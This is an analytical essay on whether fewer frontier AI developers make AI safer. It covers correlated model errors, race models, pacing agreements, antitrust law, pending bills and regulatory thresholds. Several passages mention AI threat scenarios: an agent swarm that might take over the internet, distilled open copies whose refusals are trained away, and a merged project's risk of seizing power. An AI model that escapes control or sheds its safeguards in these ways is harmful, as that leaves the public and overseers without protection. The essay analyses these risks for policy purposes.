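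Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that rejection by one employer need not mean rejection by all. Once the first employer has hired the applicant the model ranks highest, the next can hire the runner-up whom the first turned down. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one model or 90, though using different models changes which ten.

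This reply works when the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if employers hire everyone who scores above a set threshold. That is unusual in hiring but closer to how lending works. If every bank uses a model that scores a borrower too low, she may get no loan, and her rejection doesn't free up a loan for anyone else.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring by 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have received none. When each employer used a model chosen at random from a pool of 20, about 20% of applicants still received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable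 for the job.

The share without an interview was only somewhat higher when all the employers chose from one company's models. Most of the benefit therefore came from using several models rather than several companies.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models agreeing more often on their mistakes. Frontier models are the most accurate, which weakens the hope that another frontier developer will bring different errors.

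Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found something similar in 15 newer models. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 across companies, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is

0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

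This comes to 5.8% for two models from the same company and 5.1% for two from different companies. It would be 1% if their errors were unrelated, so buying the second model from another company gives only a small part of the protection that a model with unrelated errors would.

Chen then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All of the models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A few of these shared failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model appear to fail.

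Forecasting tests give more mixed results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same public internet and use similar model designs and methods for learning from human feedback. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which used events after the models' training data ended, the correlation was 0.75 among Claude models but 0.53 between Claude and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Including another company's models seems to have added some diversity, although the Qwen models were also small and older.

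*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides the best evidence for diversity. On 62 tasks, the errors of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, was only 0.12. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that better models are more alike. The sample is small, but the result shows that two leading companies' models don't always fail together.

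Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models look also depends on what one counts as independence. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that two models always get them right, and each model gets half of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.33 over the whole test, because some questions are harder. Knowing this doesn't help a doctor who wants a second opinion, since both models will still tend to be wrong about the hard cases. But human experts also tend to fail together on hard cases, so a high correlation doesn't prove that AI has made decisions less diverse.

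AI models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of the invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and found 104 names that all five invented. A malicious package under one of those names could reach customers of all four companies.

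Attackers have made little use of this so far. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and Churilov found one that someone had registered with malware after the tests. Most invented names may be specific to one model. Spracklen and colleagues, whose experiment Churilov repeated, found that 81% came from only one of the 16 models they tested.

### What another developer would add

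Whether another developer helps depends on what goes wrong.

| Failure | Would a comparable model from another company help? |
|---|---|
| An outage or bad update at one developer | Yes, if customers can switch and the other company has enough computing power |
| A developer withdraws its model | Yes |
| A cloud provider fails | Only if the other model runs on a different provider's computers |
| An attacker poisons public web pages | Only if the other developer left out or filtered those pages |
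| A mistake comes from common data or methods | Probably not much |

Entrants that catch up cheaply may do the least to diversify errors. For example, a company that trains its model on a leader's outputs is likely to copy some of the leader's mistakes. A hospital could still switch to that model during the leader's outage, and a close imitation may even be better for this than an original design, because the hospital would have to change less of its own software.

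Having fewer models can make a known flaw easier to fix. If everyone uses one hosted model, a single repair protects them all, while twelve developers would each have to make their own, and attackers could target the slowest. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. But an entrenched developer would have less reason to make repairs quickly, and an update sent to everyone can also spread a fault to everyone. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, began with an update meant to improve security. The 2026 safety report also warns that repairs to a model already in use can disrupt the services built on it.

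The two registries that host the packages in Churilov's tests could reserve the invented names, where their rules allow it. This would protect programmers whichever model they use, without requiring the developers to change their models. Nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model, because users keep their own, but those copies are also a useful backup when a hosted model goes down.

A single service can also combine several models. In simulations with 1,000 job applicants, Hedden and Raghavan found that employers did best when they all used the average of many independent rankings, slightly better than when each used its own. But combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Chen's tests, it rarely beat using the best single model, and no method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all the answers are wrong.

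A safety rule reduces the diversity of available models most if it drives out a developer that trained its models on unusual data or in an unusual way. But a developer that trains much as its rivals do may still be the only one with enough computing power to serve customers when another company's model goes down.

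## Why fewer firms may make AI safer

A hospital can switch to a second developer's model during an outage, but competition from that developer also gives the first a reason to hurry. People who favor fewer frontier developers expect the remaining ones to race less and agree on limits more easily, and they expect fewer dangerous models to exist that could be stolen. If they are right, a safety rule that drives a developer out of the market may have a benefit to weigh against the harm of losing that developer.

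### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

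A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. But in the cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

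s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

Every team chooses complete safety if µ is at least e × n, where µ is how much skill matters to winning, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. When µ is high, winning depends mostly on skill, so a team gains little by taking risks. Greater enmity and more teams both reduce safety.

The results change when teams know more. This table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of a disaster when e is 0.5.

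| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 1), two teams | Skill matters little, five teams | Skill matters a lot (µ = 5), two teams | Skill matters a lot, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams don't always add danger. If skill matters a lot and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five teams are as safe as two, because none of them gains by cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability, five can be slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

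Frontier developers know a good deal about each other, since they publish test scores and can try each other's products. Their situation is therefore closest to the bottom row, where extra teams always increase the risk. There, the leader considers only its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink this lead, which averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Losing the runner-up might therefore improve safety a lot, while losing a developer that was far behind would not improve it at all.

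The model leaves out much of what earlier sections described. It has a single race with one winner and no late entrants, and every precaution slows a team down, so no safety method also improves the product. It also has no regulator. If a law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, five teams would have at most a 10% chance of disaster. Two unregulated teams that knew each other's capabilities would have a 42% chance when skill matters little. The model therefore supports a common safety standard more strongly than it supports removing competitors.

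Korinek and Vipra argue that a company with few rivals has less reason to rush, but this also depends on how close those rivals are. A developer with one equal rival may permanently lose customers if it delays a model by a month, so two equal companies may rush as much as ten would.

Competition also doesn't rule out caution. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused despite having several close rivals, although only after an embarrassing public failure.

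### Fewer models to steal

When a developer limits a dangerous model to trusted partners, the restriction works only if other developers with comparable models do the same. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that access to any one of these models could be enough for a Chinese company to copy its abilities by distillation. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of leaking its model's abilities in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 41% with five.

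A leak matters more if the copy becomes an open-weight model, because it lacks the original developer's classifiers and users can cheaply train away its refusals. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped shrink American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

But having fewer developers might not have prevented the best-known case of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot needed only one company's model, and that model had strong safeguards. If there were only one developer, thieves who now have several targets would all focus on it. Stopping distillation would also help entrench the leading companies.

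### The attempt to slow down together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but none did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already led the field, so having few leading developers was not enough to produce an agreement.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up AI development and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several leading developers had signed a letter in July saying that the world "lacks the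 technical and governance tools" to pace progress.

Amodei's plan of September 12 has three steps:

- Each developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone followed.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

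Training would continue throughout. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is fair evidence that a few leaders can coordinate quickly, at least on a statement of intent.

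Agreeing on what to limit has been harder. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower.

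Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity would therefore favor whichever company was best at reinforcement learning. Even two developers that want limits have a commercial reason to disagree about which measure to use.

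### Why antitrust law may forbid it

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and these usually include agreements between rivals to produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

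Safety may be a poor defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called that argument an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Felstead compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract between the companies could be illegal outright. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would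 still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow some of these conversations. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say makes paid subscriptions less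 valuable.

### What the Senate bill would allow

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would create two exemptions from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance on certain AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

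The bill covers six risks: theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; damage to critical infrastructure; loss of human control; AI that improves itself in ways that could cause any of these harms; and unauthorized access. A company claiming an exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and of what they planned to restrict.

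These are serious safeguards against a price cartel, but they do less to prevent entrenchment. The companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and the notice would not be public. The text sets no time limit on a joint delay and does not require the companies to admit newcomers to their agreement. Even if the companies proved that they qualified, the attorney general could stop them by showing that the delay would probably increase the covered risks overall, but not by showing that it would keep rivals out.

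The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal. But the clause in the bill that names them applies only to information sharing, not to agreements to delay. The good-faith and purpose requirements would probably catch most such conduct anyway, but Congress could easily extend the clause to those agreements.

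A Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors argues that guidance from antitrust agencies would not be enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. It cites cybersecurity, where the agencies said in 2014 that companies could share threat information, but Congress still had to pass an exemption the next year. That precedent supports the bill's first exemption better than its second, since warning a rival about an attack doesn't hold back anyone's product.

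### The critics

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe.

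The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes charge. The request's effect on entrants doesn't depend on whether the companies are sincere, and the same was true of Altman's 2023 licensing proposal.

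Smaller developers have their own objections. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports fears that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as others were catching up. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) names among the critics Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who told the Guardian in 2023 that talk of AI wiping out humanity could distract politicians from more immediate harms. But a slowdown that bound only the leaders should help a company like Cohere, which has more to fear from standards that the leaders write together and ask governments to impose on everyone.

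The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa want slower progress but don't trust the companies to arrange it. In a September letter to Congress, they wrote that the developers' "incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness". They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on pacing, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also asked for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior, according to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). A law of this kind would avoid much of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

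### Whether an agreement would hold

Some critics compare the plan to OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits its members' production. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that anything like it will happen. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part, and she thinks technology executives are too competitive by nature.

Economic theory gives a more general reason for doubt, because it suggests that an agreement to go slowly is harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose frontier AI earns $12 billion a month, and several developers split this equally and agree to go slowly for 24 months. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole market until the others catch up, after which competition eliminates all profit. With three developers, each earns $96 billion by keeping the agreement, so cheating pays only if the others need more than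 eight months to catch up. With twelve, each earns $24 billion, so cheating pays if the others need more than two months.

So an agreement between a few companies is more stable, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement to raise prices. A pacing agreement is also harder to keep than this example suggests. If AI greatly speeds up research, the others might never catch up with a company that cheated, so they would need to detect cheating during training, before the new model reached the market. And if Meta stayed out, the members would have to accept losing customers to it or persuade the government to restrain it.

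### A single Western project

The most far-reaching version of the argument is for combining all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not keep AGI secure and that the US government would have to take charge. That same year, a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

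A single project would end racing between Western companies and would not need an antitrust exemption. It could also pool their computing power. If that gave it a longer lead over China, it could use some of that time for safety work. The government could also protect it with security that no company can match.

However, a merged Western project would still have a Chinese rival. Suppose five Western teams and one Chinese team are racing, with a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.3, and know nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 44% chance of disaster. Merging the Western teams leaves two teams in the race. If China sees the merger as a threat and enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 50%. The merger makes the race safer only if enmity stays below 0.9. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that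 a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals to sabotage it.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, finds it unclear how a single project would affect racing and security, and tentatively opposes the idea, mainly because that would concentrate so much power. A single project would also have no equally capable Western rival that might detect or resist an attempt to seize power. The objection about power seems decisive unless a single project would reduce the danger from racing by far more than anyone has yet shown.

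Such a project might also outlast the emergency that justified it. After the Second World War, Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over American nuclear materials and reactors. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

### Few at a time, or the same few for ever

Three developers can reach an agreement more easily than thirty, but they don't have to be the same three as ten years ago. Similarly, fewer frontier developers means fewer models to steal, however long those developers have been at the frontier. These benefits need concentration but not entrenchment. Whether a pacing agreement provides concentration without entrenchment depends on what it limits.

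| Kind of limit | Example | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling | Nobody may pass 110 until safeguards are ready | It can catch up while the leader waits |
| A speed limit | Nobody may improve by more than 10% a year | It stays 20% behind |
| A closed list | Only today's leaders may pass 90 | It can never catch up |

OpenAI's November proposal is closest to a ceiling. Amodei's plan discusses limits on the rate of progress, which could preserve the present ranking if they applied equally to everyone. He says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A ceiling is therefore the better choice for anyone worried about entrenchment. But more developers would reach the frontier under a ceiling, so the agreement would get harder to maintain the longer it lasted.

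A government could instead fix the number of companies and let firms compete for the places. The economist Harold Demsetz suggested in 1968 that companies could bid for the right to be a monopoly, with the contract going to whichever offered customers the best terms. Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that the first winner gains experience and equipment that make it hard to beat when the contract comes up for renewal. This problem would be worse in AI if the winners could use their models to speed up their research.

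Freedom from pressure is harder to separate from entrenchment. A developer that might lose its place next year has a reason to hurry, however few rivals it has today. It also has less to lose by breaking an agreement. In the earlier example, if each of the three developers expected to keep its place for six months instead of 24, it would gain from cheating once the others needed more than two months to catch up, instead of more than eight. Some of the safety that people hope to gain from having fewer developers therefore depends on entrenchment.

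A common safety standard could replace part of that security, because an entrant can't get ahead by skipping tests that every firm has to run. A pacing agreement could also admit any developer that reached the frontier, on the same terms as the founding members, and expire unless the government renewed it. Congress could make such terms a condition of an antitrust exemption, but the bill as introduced does not.

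## Counting the cost of entrenchment when a safety rule is chosen

A safety rule can be worth having even if it entrenches the leading developers, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes. To compare the two, a lawmaker has to estimate the rule's direct effect on safety, how much it raises the chance of a lasting oligopoly, and how much worse off people would be under one. Nobody has good estimates of these, but a hypothetical example can illustrate how to combine them.

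### When a rule breaks even

Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if the number of developers stayed the same. The rule would also raise the chance of a lasting oligopoly from 40% to 50%. If a catastrophe is 2 points more likely under such an oligopoly than in a contestable market, the rule changes the overall chance of catastrophe by

−0.2 + (0.50 − 0.40) × 2 = 0

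Counting only safety, the rule leaves overall risk unchanged. If the oligopoly added only 1 point, the rule would reduce overall risk by 0.1 points, and if it added 3, the rule would increase overall risk by 0.1 points.

The 2 points are a net figure. Weaker outside checks, lost safety methods, timid regulators and shared failures would raise it, while less racing and fewer models to steal would lower it. If the total were negative, entrenchment would be a reason to adopt the rule.

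An analyst can easily count the same harm twice. If the 0.2 points come from comparing a world with the rule to a world without it, they already include entrenchment's effect on safety, so the analyst shouldn't subtract that effect again. Lost safety innovation also shouldn't be counted both in the 2 points and as a separate item.

People who value dispersed power for its own sake can add that value in the same units by asking how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept to avoid a lasting oligopoly that was as safe as a contestable market. If the answer is 0.5 points, the expected harm from entrenchment rises to 0.10 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.25 points, which is more than the risk the rule removes. The rule would then break even only if the oligopoly added 1.5 points to the chance of catastrophe. The 0.5 must leave out the danger of a coup, which belongs in the 2 points. Someone who thinks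 unused power does no harm would use zero instead of 0.5. Higher prices should be counted separately, in money.

### What it is worth to be able to undo a mistake

A legislature can repeal a rule quickly, but the companies that the rule kept out may not come back. How much this matters depends on what the government might learn later.

Suppose a lasting oligopoly is equally likely to add nothing or 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an average of 2. If nobody can undo the oligopoly, the expected harm from the rule's entrenching effect is 0.2 points, as before. Now suppose the government will find out which is true and can reopen the market after only a quarter of the harm has occurred. The expected harm falls to 0.10 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.05 points. Being able to correct the mistake therefore reduces the expected harm by 0.15 points, three quarters of the rule's direct benefit.

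Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in 1974, using the example of whether to build on wild land. They showed that when better information is coming, it is worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible step. In the AI example, the 0.15 points are a benefit of designs that keep entry possible. They are not a further penalty on the original rule, because the 2 points are already the figure for an oligopoly that nobody can break.

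A catastrophe may be even harder to undo than an oligopoly, so waiting for better information is also risky. If the rule's benefit were spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay would lose 0.02 points. If half of the benefit came in the first year, the delay would lose 0.1 points. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet is a reason to expect something closer to the second case. A government that shares this fear should probably adopt the rule now, in a form that new companies can survive, instead of waiting to learn how harmful entrenchment is.

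### Four ways to load the cost

How much a rule entrenches the leaders depends partly on how its cost varies with a company's size. Take the earlier entrant, which must spend $1.8 billion to earn $2.0 billion in margins, and an incumbent with margins of $20 billion. Suppose they might face one of these rules:

- Fixed duties, such as writing safety reports, cost every developer $300 million.
- A tax adds 10% to the cost of computing, on which the entrant spends $1 billion and the incumbent $10 billion.
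- Strict liability comes with compulsory insurance, which costs 4% of margins, or 8% for a newcomer without a safety record.
- A licensing agency refuses 15% of finished models. The incumbent's new model would have added $4 billion to its margins.

| Rule | Expected cost to the entrant | Entrant's gain from entering | Expected cost as a share of the incumbent's margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties | $300m | −$100m | 1.5% |
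| Computing tax | $100m | $100m | 5% |
| Liability with insurance | $160m | $40m | 4% |
| Licence | $300m | −$100m | 3% |

With these numbers, fixed duties and licences keep the entrant out, although they cost the incumbent least. A safety report takes about as much work for a model with one million customers as for one with a hundred million.

A computing tax rises with the amount of computing a developer uses, but in this example a rate above 20% would still keep the entrant out. If the first $1 billion of computing were exempt, the entrant would owe nothing and the incumbent would save only a tenth of its tax bill. The tax's weakness is that careful and careless developers pay the same rate, even on the computing they use for safety tests. It works better for funding oversight than for replacing it.

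Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. Without insurance, this favors small companies, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected yearly cost is $100 million for a company that could pay in full, but only $2 million for a company with $2 billion in assets. Lawyers call the poorer company judgment-proof, and Trout lists this as one of the problems that insurance can correct.

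Compulsory insurance makes the small company pay for the whole risk. A premium that rose with sales, as in the table, would be easier on entrants. But if the main danger is theft of the model, a developer with few customers may be as risky as one with many, and the premium becomes another fixed cost.

Trout favors a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes and encourages a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the mandate through its own insurance company. This could help small developers, which find it harder to spread their risks. However, the incumbents would probably dominate a mutual, and could then set the price a new rival pays for its compulsory insurance. A regulator would need to guarantee newcomers membership and check that their premiums reflect their risks.

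Under a licensing rule, an entrant must pay for the tests and also risks being refused. In the example, any chance of refusal above 10% makes entry unprofitable, because the entrant has already spent $1.8 billion by the time it gets the answer. A newcomer also has no reputation with the regulator. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this kind of rule through American drug regulation, in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The paper notes that a company with a good reputation at the agency can expect faster approval and a better chance of getting it.

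Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval systems may work only where there are few enough companies to watch them all, though they say there is no proof of this. If they are right, a licensing agency could come to see new entrants as a threat to its own work.

One question is whether developers should need approval before a large training run, since thieves could steal a model before its release. Earlier approval would also spare a new company from building a model it could never sell, but the agency would have no finished model to test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing later, with developers above a computing threshold submitting their models to the Department of Energy before release.

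Licences also do little to stop people who ignore them. In his Brookings essay, Wheeler recalls closing a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter, and he expects "pirate AI" to run on open models in the same way. A licence requirement could therefore keep out law-abiding entrants without stopping the users who worry regulators most.

### Size thresholds

The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt them. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.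 Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law's penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, names only large developers.

A revenue threshold protects entrants, because a company usually has little revenue while it builds its first frontier model. It doesn't protect a rich newcomer such as Meta, which has little need for protection.

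The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first set the bill's threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. According to a later analysis by the committee, legislators then addressed opponents' concerns by raising it to $500 million and dropping independent audits, which would have been required from 2030. The higher threshold helped smaller companies, but dropping the audits mostly helped the large ones.

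New York's RAISE Act now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and exempts universities that do academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Starting January 1, 2027, the section in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to register and share the cost of the office that oversees them. This is much milder than a licence, since the section penalizes late or false filings but gives no grounds for refusing to register a developer.

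The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if it considers the model equally capable. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one powerful model has much the same duties as Google. It therefore misses fewer dangerous models than SB 53 but does less to protect new entrants.

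All these thresholds reduce the fixed costs that keep companies out. They don't reduce the power of companies already at the frontier, and they leave some risky developers with few or no duties.

### Rules aimed at large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the rules on the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare start-ups, reduce the pressure towards concentration, and let officials focus their limited time on the developers that matter most.

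Part of their case is that training computation has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they have more time to work on a question, and a limit on training computation doesn't account for that. Lawyers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Companies could exploit those decisions to stay just under the limit.

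A rule for the whole company can also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a spy who steals a training method. A developer might try to escape the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

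Their threshold, like the exemption OpenAI proposed in 2023, does little for companies trying to reach the frontier. If the entrant in the example spent most of its $1.8 billion in one year, it would come under the full rules before selling anything.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. Large developers would need yearly audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Licensed outside bodies would assess whether the very large developers' precautions are adequate. But a developer that sells nothing would fall into neither group. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded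 in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without releasing a product.

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 in late October partly to close this gap. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years, whatever their revenue. It would require assessments by state-licensed examiners and let officials limit the computing power developers use.

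The next table applies each threshold to two imaginary developers. The laboratory has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Law or proposal | Do the main duties cover a laboratory that spent $1.2bn last year and has no revenue? | Do they cover a small company that spent $10m copying a leader's model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once it offers the model in Europe | Only above 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates the model |
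| FRONTIER Act | No | No |
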